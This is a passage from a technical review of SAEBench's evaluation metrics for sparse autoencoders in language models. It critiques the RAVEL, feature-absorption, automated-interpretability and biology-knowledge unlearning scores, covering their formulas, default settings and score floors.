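| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

Only the OpenAI SAE performed about as well as the neurons, and none of the SAEs performed nearly as well as DAS. DAS's success shows that the model represents the two attributes in separable directions, which an SAE could in principle have found. The authors regard the OpenAI SAE's lead over the other SAEs as a sign that the test measures real progress, because TopK SAEs like it also achieve a better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity.

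The neuron baseline is not impressive. Each task has 1,600 swaps, one for every ordered pair of the 40 cities. With at most six continents, at least a sixth of the pairs must share a continent. Swapping the whole activation would therefore score at least about 58% on this task if the model gave the second city's answers, and more if the cities cluster on a few continents. The neuron mask swapped 89% of the numbers at layer 1, which is close to swapping everything.

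Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *MIB*, a broader benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. In its test of how well methods locate a concept inside a model, DAS did best and SAE latents were no better than neurons. That test includes RAVEL as one of its tasks, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The findings are not fully independent, because Atticus Geiger is an author of *RAVEL*, both later papers and the work that introduced DAS.

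### What a learned mask measures

Sparse probing, SCR and TPP choose latents with a fixed formula, while RAVEL trains a mask to choose them, separately for each SAE and on the same goal that it then scores. This avoids penalising an SAE whose best latents a crude formula would miss. But the score then depends on the mask as well as the SAE, so a well-trained mask may make up for a poor SAE.

Suppose that swapping latent A moves the model's answer from France towards Japan by 1 unit and from French towards Japanese by 0.4. Latent B has the same effect on the country but moves the language by −0.4. A person inspecting either latent would see that it mixes the two attributes. If the effects add up, a mask that includes both latents moves the country by 2 and leaves the language unchanged. The SAE then gets credit for separating country from language, even though neither latent separates them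 on its own.

The mask can also be large. SCR and TPP limit the number of ablated latents to N, but the RAVEL settings that Karvonen and colleagues list include no such limit and no penalty on size. In the GPT-2 experiment, the country mask for the OpenAI SAE covered about 70% of the latents active at layer 1. A mask that large does little to show where the model stores a city's country. Without a size limit, the mask can also include all the narrow latents that a concept has been split into, so splitting need not lower the score. This may explain why the training penalty that *C²R* (2026) adds to BatchTopK SAEs reduced feature splitting and absorption but left the RAVEL score about the same.

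Korznikov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They froze a BatchTopK SAE's encoder at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. At an L0 of 160, this SAE scored 0.63 on RAVEL, while fully trained ones scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at that L0 and above. The researchers call the scores equivalent, which overstates their similarity, since a gap of about 0.1 is large for this metric. But if an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the SAE with a random encoder still achieves more than half of the trained SAEs' gain over that baseline. Some of that gain probably comes from the mask.

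The mask can swap a latent or leave it alone, but it can't split a latent that represents two attributes or rotate a decoder direction. Masks over neurons have the same restriction, and in GPT-2 Small they scored more than 20 points below DAS. RAVEL is therefore better evidence that some combination of latents can control an attribute than that individual latents represent it. Like steering, a swap can also succeed even if it omits some of the latents that carry the concept.

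### The omitted reconstruction error

Unlike SCR and TPP, SAEBench's RAVEL does not add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back lowered both the cause and disentanglement scores, often by about 0.02 for disentanglement. A likely reason is that the error for Paris contains information the SAE failed to capture, possibly including the city's country, and this works against the swap.

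Leaving out the reconstruction error means that RAVEL partly measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. If the model stops answering "French", the country latents may also carry the language, or the SAE may have lost the language when it rebuilt the activation. Huang and colleagues warned that a larger reconstruction error makes an SAE less faithful to the model under study. Chaudhary and Geiger measured the effect of this error by inserting reconstructions without swapping anything. At layer 1, GPT-2 Small still gave the right country for 95% of prompts with the OpenAI SAE, but for only 56% with the Bloom SAE. The Bloom SAE's low score at that layer may therefore have little to do with how well it separates country from continent.

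The Apollo e2e+ds SAE gave a stranger result. With its plain reconstruction at layer 1, the model named the correct country only 1% of the time, yet after a swap with the trained mask it named the intended country 86% of the time. The mask may have produced a mixture of values that works much better than either city's own reconstruction, which would be an extreme case of a mask making up for a poor SAE. The two measurements may also have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

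SAEs with a high L0 may also score better on RAVEL partly because the scores depend on reconstruction, though having more active latents available for the mask could have the same effect. *AdaptiveK* (2025) introduces an SAE that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text. In its RAVEL tests, some older architectures matched or beat the new one, but only at an L0 above 1,000.

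### Recent use and the restriction to one model

Researchers have continued to report RAVEL scores for new SAEs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) includes RAVEL in a comparison of SAEs for language models from which some weights have been removed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives results for SAEs trained on rescaled activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For one configuration, five SAEs trained with different seeds had average scores of 0.698 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.717 for disentanglement. The disentanglement score had a standard deviation of 0.009 between SAEs, so a lead of 0.01 for a single SAE could easily be due to its training seed.

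RAVEL scores from different papers may not be comparable. *AdaptiveK* and *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes SAEs whose latents can also be negative, both describe finding the relevant latents with probes. Huang and colleagues originally used probes too, but SAEBench trains a mask instead. The two papers' scores may therefore reflect a different way of choosing latents, or they may come from SAEBench's default code, in which case only the descriptions are wrong.

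SAEBench's RAVEL is also tied to Gemma-2-2B. Chanin reports that its code has fixed sets of entities and prompts for that model, so he could not include RAVEL in his tests of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. Even for Gemma, he had to patch the code to run it with a recent version of the Transformers library. The SAEBench package's PyPI page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explains how to run the evaluation on the right part of another model. But a fair test would also need a new selection of facts, because RAVEL can't measure whether an SAE separates Paris's country from its language if the model can't correctly name the country.

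## The absorption score

RAVEL gives an SAE credit when some combination of latents carries a concept, so it can't show whether the latent that seems to represent the concept fails to fire on some examples of it. The absorption score tests for such failures. Chanin and colleagues describe a clear case in a 16k Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S, and anyone who inspected its activations would probably call it the "starts with S" latent. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", fires instead.

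The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the team asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated latent 1085, the logit for "S" (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) fell by more than 6 relative to the average logit for the other letters. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After the team removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent made little difference, so the model was using that component to identify the first letter as S.

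Chanin and colleagues also proved that the L1 penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one, and let $\delta$ be the part of $f_1$ that the "short" latent takes over. The two decoder directions are then $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On "short", the latents take the values $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

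$$(1 - \delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the sum of the latents is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent is off. The team also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data, although that SAE has no such penalty.

### Why first letters

Finding where a latent fails to fire requires knowing every case where it should fire, and its strongest activations show only where it does. First letters make this possible because a program can label every token made of English letters, without annotators or doubtful cases. They also form a strict hierarchy, since the token "short" always starts with S. Gemma-2-2B can also name first letters reliably, even for long tokens, although its accuracy at spelling whole words falls with length.

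### From probe to score

Karvonen and colleagues take all vocabulary tokens that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space, and use 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each letter, they train a logistic regression probe on the model's activations. The probe's weight vector, scaled to unit length, is the ground-truth direction $p$ for that letter.

The next step finds the letter's main latents by k-sparse probing. The best single latent always counts as one. A second also counts if adding it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, and so on up to k = 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tokens labelled S that really start with S) and recall (the share of S-tokens the probe finds). This step is meant to allow for feature splitting. In one SAE at layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Including the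 second raised F1 by about 0.08, while further latents added less than 0.01 each. They report that any cutoff between 0.01 and 0.05 detects such splits well.

The evaluation then measures how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies on a test token. Latent $i$ contributes $h_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, with $d_i$ scaled to length one, and the full activation contains $x \cdot p$. Let $M$ be the sum of the main latents' contributions and $B$ the sum for the absorbing latents, which are other latents with positive contributions. A token counts as a case of absorption if

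1. the probe classifies it correctly,
2. $M < x \cdot p$, so the main latents don't account for the whole signal, and
3. $B / (x \cdot p) \geq \tau_{\text{pa}}$, so the absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share of it.

Its score is then

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{B}{B + M}$$

Suppose that on "short" the main latents contribute 2, the absorbing latents contribute 3, and the activation contains 6. The main latents fall short of 6, and the absorbing latents supply 3/6 = 0.5 of the signal, which satisfies the third condition if the minimum is 0.5 or lower. The score is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The remaining 1 in the activation comes from the decoder's bias, the SAE's reconstruction error, and any latents with negative contributions. In the idealised proof above, $M = 1 - \delta$ and $B = \delta$, so the score equals $\delta$.

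Tokens that the probe classifies correctly but fail another condition score 0. The evaluation averages the scores of all correctly classified tokens and reports one minus the mean, so higher is better. If 90 of 100 tokens score 0 and the other 10 score 0.6, the mean is 0.06 and the reported score is 0.94.

### What changed from the original metric

The original metric is binary for each token. Chanin and colleagues look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is off. They then put each token in a prompt that asks for its first letter and estimate the effect of ablating each latent. They count a token as absorption if the latent with the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of tokens that meet these criteria divided by the number that the probe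 classifies correctly.

Ablation shows that the model uses the absorbing latent, but the method stops working in later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has almost no effect, whether or not absorption has occurred. Ablation is also slow and needs a prompt on which the model reliably does the task. Measuring projections avoids these problems, though the suite's own Gemma SAEs are at layer 12, where ablation would still have worked.

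The original metric also misses milder cases. In a toy experiment in which the strength of the general feature varied, Chanin and colleagues found that its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific feature was also present. Once the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the latent stopped firing. They called the weak firing partial absorption and acknowledged that their metric couldn't detect it or absorption shared by several latents. When Karvonen and colleagues inspected real SAEs by hand, they found that most cases in some SAEs were partial, shared or both. The token in the worked example would score 0 under the original metric because its main latents are still active.

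Chanin and colleagues had sketched these changes in an appendix, but they required absorbing latents to supply at least a share $\tau_c$ of the signal and main latents to supply at most a share $\tau_m$. SAEBench's second condition corresponds to $\tau_m = 1$, the loosest useful setting. Chanin and colleagues thought that counting partial cases gives a better idea of the overall level of absorption, while requiring the main latents to be off is more relevant to someone who wants to use a latent as a classifier.

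### Three filters that are switched off

SAEBench has three settings that could separate absorbing latents from other active ones, but the published defaults disable all of them:

| Setting | What it could require | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{\text{ps}}$ | A minimum cosine similarity with the probe direction | −1 | Every latent passes |
| $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ | A minimum share of the signal from absorbing latents | 0 | Any positive amount passes |
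| $A_{\max}$ | A maximum number of absorbing latents | All latents in the SAE | No limit |

One argument for leaving them off is that counting shared absorption needs another setting that is "hard to set in a principled way", which is partly why Chanin and colleagues had avoided it. But with these defaults, any active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small the contribution. In the worked example, one latent that contributes 3 gives a score of 0.6, and so do thirty latents that contribute 0.1 each, although only the first case resembles latent 1085. With a limit of one absorbing latent, the second case would score 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05.

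Small contributions can arise by chance. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size and is positive half of the time. Suppose that 80 unrelated latents are active at a strength of 5. The 40 or so with positive similarities contribute about 3.3 in total to the letter's signal, and the others about −3.3. These contributions cancel, but the formula counts only the positive ones. If the main latents contribute 5 out of 6, the token scores 3.3 / 8.3, or 0.4, even though there is no absorption.

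A stricter $\tau_{\text{ps}}$ would remove much of this. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe. A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude more than 99% of random directions, while their cutoff of 0.025 would let through about one in nine. They could use the looser value because its only purpose was to avoid unnecessary ablations. Real decoder directions aren't random, so any cutoff would still admit some latents that are merely related to the letter. The line between splitting and absorption is also partly conventional. For example, a latent for words that start with "St" would count as a main latent if it raised F1 by 0.04, but as a potential absorber if it raised F1 by 0.02.

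The defaults matter even more when the main latents are completely off. Then $M = 0$ and the formula gives $B / B = 1$, whether the other latents supply 5 of the 6 units or only 0.1. Since some active latent will almost always have a small positive contribution, nearly every miss counts as total absorption. A minimum share of 0.5 would keep the 5-unit case and drop the 0.1-unit case.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, a letter's main latents fired on only 9–70% of its tokens. No other latent had absorbed the rest, according to a probe-based criterion adapted from Chanin and colleagues. The SAEs had no latent for the letter. Under SAEBench's formula and defaults, main latents that fire on 9% of a letter's tokens would give an absorption of about 0.91 or more for that letter, even though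 no latent had absorbed it. The original metric could instead give a low absorption rate to an SAE that never learned the letter, which would make the SAE look good.

Karvonen and colleagues find less absorption at higher L0, even though more active latents should mean more overlap by chance. This suggests that chance overlap doesn't dominate the score in practice, but it doesn't show whether the score measures absorption or only misses. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. A score that treats every miss as absorption would improve with L0 for that reason alone.

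Some later papers report additional information that helps distinguish an SAE whose letter latents have gaps from one that has no letter latents. *AdaptiveK* describes two outputs, the mean absorption fraction and a stricter full absorption rate, which is the share of tokens that meet the conditions for full absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4, and a requirement of this kind makes the distinction possible.

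### One spelling task for every hierarchy

Absorption can in principle affect any pair of concepts in which one implies the other. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of pig and mammal, and India and Asia. The score tests only spelling, but SAEBench uses it to compare architectures and widths in general. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because a token always has the same first letter. In another toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption was weaker in that case, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present. Many concepts in ordinary text probably have similar exceptions. The evaluation also gives every vocabulary token equal weight, so a rare word fragment counts as much as a common word.

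In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, an undated post that has not been peer reviewed, Jakub Dvořák tested two kinds of absorption metric on whether a token is capitalised. His projection metric found absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The ablation metric found none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and none in 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B did the task with 91% accuracy, and the ablation metric detected absorption in spelling at the same layer, so the zeros aren't explained by the model being unable to do the task or by ablation failing at that layer.

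Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for capitalisation, which an SAE may spread over several latents. But the ablation metric requires one dominant latent, so a score of zero doesn't rule out absorption shared by several. His projection metric also differs from SAEBench's default. It flags a token only when a single latent dominates, while the default adds up all positive contributions and would probably report more absorption. The result covers only one property and one family of SAEs, so it shows that the two approaches can disagree outside spelling, but not which is more accurate.

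His experiments also show an advantage of projections. When he varied the prompts for the same SAE so that the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation metric's absorption rate nearly tripled, from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection metric's rate stayed near 0.60. The ablation metric therefore partly reflects how well the model does the task.

Extending the test to other hierarchies requires reliable labels. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the mean and full absorption measures to families of concepts as well as letters. It also excludes any letter for which the probe on the model's activations has an F1 score of 0.6 or less, because a poor probe doesn't provide reliable ground truth.

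A method that doesn't need labels could cover far more concepts. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token, as with latents 6510 and 1085. The post reports that this doesn't work in practice. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder might reveal absorption. In their toy models, an absorbing latent's decoder direction includes the general concept, while its encoder responds only to the specific one. They caution that mismatches can have other causes.

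## Automated interpretability scores

In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. A language model judge then uses only that description to predict whether the latent fires on other passages. If the predictions are right, the latent's behaviour is regular enough to put into words. Unlike the absorption score, this method doesn't need a list of the cases where the latent should fire.

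### The two phases

SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for both roles. The evaluation runs 2 million tokens of the Pile through the model under study and picks 1,000 latents that are not dead. For each latent, it collects the passages with the highest activations and some others, sampled with probability proportional to activation strength. It marks the activating tokens with double angle brackets, and GPT-4o mini writes a description of what those tokens have in common, such as "rooms in a house".

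The second phase uses 14 passages without brackets, in shuffled order. Ten are random, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, and two are sampled by activation strength. The judge reads the description and predicts which passages would activate the latent. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, built such passages with SAEBench's code. Each was 21 tokens long, and in 180 of 200 the strongest activation was on the middle token.

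Karvonen and colleagues define the score as the accuracy of these answers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $M$ is the number of passages, $y_m$ is 1 if the latent fires on passage $m$ and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's answer. That paper calls the result "average precision", but the formula is plain accuracy, and "average precision" usually refers to a different measure. The SAE's score is the average over the 1,000 latents.

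### From simulation to detection

Steven Bills and others at OpenAI introduced automated interpretability scores in 2023 to evaluate explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on every token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. This method, called simulation, is expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents, compared with $1,300 for its own pipeline using Llama 3.1.

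Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe that pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argue that because an SAE latent is off on nearly every token, predicting whether it fires captures most of what there is to predict. Two of their tests need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

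Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in legal texts. The description "the word 'the'" would score well in fuzzing, because it picks out the right tokens, but badly in detection, because almost every passage contains "the". The description "legal texts" would score well in detection. SAEBench uses detection, so it would not penalize this description for leaving out the token.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection is therefore a reasonable but far from perfect substitute for human judgement.

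### A floor of 0.71

Ten of the 14 passages are random, and most latents rarely fire. If none of the ten activates the latent, a judge who ignores the description and always answers no is right 10 times out of 14, for a score of 0.71. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages, would give that judge 0.5. The table compares the two measures:

| Judge's answers | Activating passages found (of 4) | Random passages wrongly chosen (of 10) | SAEBench score | Balanced accuracy |
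|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 4 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Generous | 4 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Perfect | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cautious judge misses half of the activating passages and still ties with one who finds them all.

Published scores look less impressive against this floor. Chanin measured an average of 0.839 on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, or 11.7 correct answers out of 14, which is 44% of the way from 0.71 to 1. If the judge never chose a random passage by mistake, it found fewer than two of the four activating passages on average. It may instead have found more and wrongly chosen some random ones, which could give the same score.

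The floor also varies between SAEs, because a random passage sometimes activates the latent, which makes "no" the wrong answer. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on about 2% of tokens in a 4k SAE and 0.12% in a 65k SAE. If firings were spread evenly over the text, about a third of random 21-token passages would activate the average latent in the first SAE, but only 2.5% would in the second. Always answering no would then score 0.47 on the first and 0.70 on the second. The real difference is probably smaller, since a few latents account for many of the firings and firings tend to cluster. But Karvonen and colleagues report that scores generally rise with width in every architecture, and some of that rise could come from latents firing less often rather than being easier to interpret.

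### Neurons, PCA and a random model

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on three alternatives to SAE latents: MLP neurons (the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers), PCA directions and single channels of the residual stream. The Gemma Scope SAEs scored clearly higher than all three.

Sparsity alone could explain part of this lead. A unit that is active in many random passages is hard to describe from its strongest examples, and the judge can't do well on it by answering no by default. Paulo and colleagues tested this by counting only the most active neurons on each token. This made the neurons more interpretable, but they still scored well below SAE latents, so sparsity doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

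Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, and the SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher. Even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find latents in it that respond to particular words, and such latents are easy to describe. A good score therefore shows that a latent follows a recognisable pattern in the text, which need not be a concept the model has learned.

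### Weak separation between architectures

Automated interpretability has rarely shown clear differences between kinds of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier researchers struggled to find statistically significant differences, for example in the paper that introduced Gated SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in August 2024 that most variants performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU SAE. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues often found it hard to distinguish TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, on this metric and others.

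The architectures may be equally interpretable, or the test may be too coarse to separate them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) compared the effect of architecture with that of choices in the scoring procedure, using SAEBench's SAEs for Pythia-160M and newly trained ones for Apertus-8B, an open model. Architecture accounted for a negligible share of the variance in detection scores on Pythia-160M. On Apertus-8B, it accounted for 11%, while the choice of text collection accounted for 50%. The difference between architectures also depended on the metric. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation but only 0.01 in fuzzing.

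These shares are approximate and come from a comparison of only three architectures. Real differences may still exist, but the shares make it risky to compare scores from papers that used different texts or prompts.

### How far a score depends on the passages and the judge

The same study measured whether individual latents keep their scores when one part of the procedure changes. It used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent gets the same score each time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for detection:

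| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the writer made much less difference than drawing new passages from the same texts. The low values for text collections are partly justified, since a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That reason does not apply to a new random draw from the same texts, yet the ten latents with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another only about as much as chance would predict.

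Averages were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The same contrast probably holds for SAEBench. If each of 14 answers has an 84% chance of being right, the standard error is about 0.10 for one latent's score and about 0.003 for the average over 1,000 latents. Chanin measured a similar spread of 0.004 between runs. The score is therefore usable as an average for an SAE but is a poor guide to which latents to trust.

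Van der Ben and colleagues kept the judge fixed, so their results don't show how much the judge matters. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges give lower scores, while descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about the same. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger judge would therefore probably raise SAEBench's scores without any change in the SAEs, so scores from different judges shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

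### Shortcuts in marked passages

Fuzzing was the least reliable of the metrics that van der Ben and colleagues tested, and Chen found another problem with it. In the GPT-2 Small fuzzing data on Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of latents and their scoring results, 91% of the activating passages had the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

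Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't need their reconstructed positions, still reached 0.969. This shows that someone could get a high score on this data without reading the description, but Chen found no clear evidence that the language models had used either shortcut to get the stored scores.

SAEBench's judge sees no marks, so these rules can't be used there. Always answering no is a different shortcut, which works because the passages are unbalanced. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description. For SAEBench, this would mean printing at least 0.71 next to 0.839 for a latent that no random passage activates. Giving the judge another latent's description would be a useful second check, since any score it still gets can't come from the correct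 description.

### Scoring without a description

A low score can also mean that the first model wrote a poor description of a clear latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity with intruder detection. The evaluator sees five passages, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The intruder comes from passages that activate other latents. The four activating passages have similar activation strengths, which can fall anywhere in the latent's range, so the test covers weak activations that SAEBench seldom samples.

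The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time on average, and above 80% for a third of the latents. Several language models did the same task, and their scores for each latent correlated with the human scores at 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' scores mostly made latents look less interpretable than the human scores did. GPT-4o mini was not tested, so its agreement with people on this task is unknown.

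Intruder detection marks the activating tokens in the other passages and random tokens in the intruder, so an evaluator might identify the intruder by its oddly placed marks instead of its content. Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs much less computation and makes no meaningful use of marks. It checks whether a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, places activating passages closer to one another than to the rest. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores, probably because the embedding reflects the whole passage more than the token on which the latent fires. CE-Bench, another suite, also works without a judge.

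### Predictable firing and importance to the model

A description that is too broad can still score well when the non-activating passages are random. Suppose a latent fires only on French cities and its description is "cities". The judge will accept all four activating passages and reject every random passage that mentions no city. If one of the ten random passages mentions Chicago, the score is 13/14, or 0.93, although the description is wrong about most of the world's cities. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating passages needs refinement. Passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder test.

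The same weakness hides absorption. A latent for female names that fails to fire on "Lily" can still get a perfect score with the description "female names", because few random passages contain "Lily" and no other female name. This may be why an SAE can do well on automated interpretability and badly on absorption.

Even an exact description covers only when a latent fires, not what the model does with it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It has no simple pattern in the input, and its detection score was only 0.6 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. To score such latents, they describe the effect of activating them and measure how well the description fits the resulting text:

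$$S = \operatorname{mean} \log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \operatorname{mean} \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})$$

Here $z$ is the description and $p$ is the probability a scorer model assigns to it after reading the text. The comparison holds the intervention's strength fixed, because a strong enough intervention can make the subject model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe.

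Among the tested latents, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so some latents that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. SAEBench's automated interpretability score does not measure these effects, so a latent can get a perfect score if its firing is predictable, even if it makes no difference to the model's output.

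## The unlearning score

The unlearning score tests how well latents can be used to remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous field while keeping the rest of its knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) developed the method in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, and all three later helped Karvonen and colleagues build it into SAEBench.

The hazardous subject is biological weapons and pandemics. WMDP-bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as bioterrorism, viral vectors and enhanced pathogens. Users must request access to this data before running the evaluation, according to the package's PyPI page.

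### Choosing and clamping the latents

The evaluation first measures how often each latent fires on two collections of text, each with 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The forget text is a corpus of biology papers that comes with WMDP-bio, and the retain text is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The evaluation discards every latent that fires on more than a set share of the retain tokens. It then ranks the remaining latents by how often they fire on the forget text and keeps the top 10 or 20.

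The limit on the retain text is either 1% or 0.1% of tokens. Four invented latents show the difference:

| Latent fires on | Forget text | Retain text | With a limit of 1% | With a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in brackets | 9% | 4% | Discarded | Discarded |
| Viruses | 6% | 0.4% | Ranked first | Discarded |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 2% | 0.02% | Ranked second | Ranked first |
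| Castles | 0% | 0.3% | Ranked last | Discarded |

The stricter limit gives more protection to ordinary text, but here it also loses the latent for viruses.

Whenever a chosen latent fires, the evaluation sets it to a fixed negative value $-c$. When the latent is off, it stays at zero. If the SAE's reconstruction error stays in place, as it does in SCR, clamping latent $i$ changes the activation to

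$$x' = x - (h_i + c)\,d_i$$

For a latent with a value of 5 and $c = 100$, this pushes the activations 105 units against the latent's direction. SCR and TPP use zero ablation, a stricter test, which would remove only 5 units.

The altered model then answers the WMDP-bio questions and questions from four subjects in MMLU, a general exam benchmark: US history, geography, computer science and human aging. To exclude lucky guesses, both tests use only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so accuracy starts at 100%. A model that always chose "A" would be right in only 6 of the 24. Farrell and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, an earlier Google model, answered 560 WMDP-bio questions correctly in the standard format but only 172 in every order. For Gemma-2-2B, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reports 522 such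 questions in WMDP-bio and 305 in the MMLU subjects. Both papers used versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

### From 16 settings to one number

SAEBench tries two limits on the retain text, two numbers of latents (10 and 20) and four clamping strengths (25, 50, 100 and 200), which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 settings. It keeps the settings with an MMLU accuracy above 0.99 and takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them. The charts show higher scores as better. Karvonen and colleagues don't give a formula for this reversal, but the natural one is

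$$\text{unlearning score} = 1 - \min_{s \,:\, A_{\text{MMLU}}(s) > 0.99} A_{\text{WMDP}}(s)$$

where $s$ is a setting and $A$ the accuracy on each test. A score of 0.4 would then mean that the model lost 40% of the hazardous questions it used to answer reliably.

The hard cut-off can make a few unrelated questions decisive. With 300 MMLU questions, an accuracy above 0.99 allows at most two mistakes. Suppose that three of the settings give these results for two SAEs:

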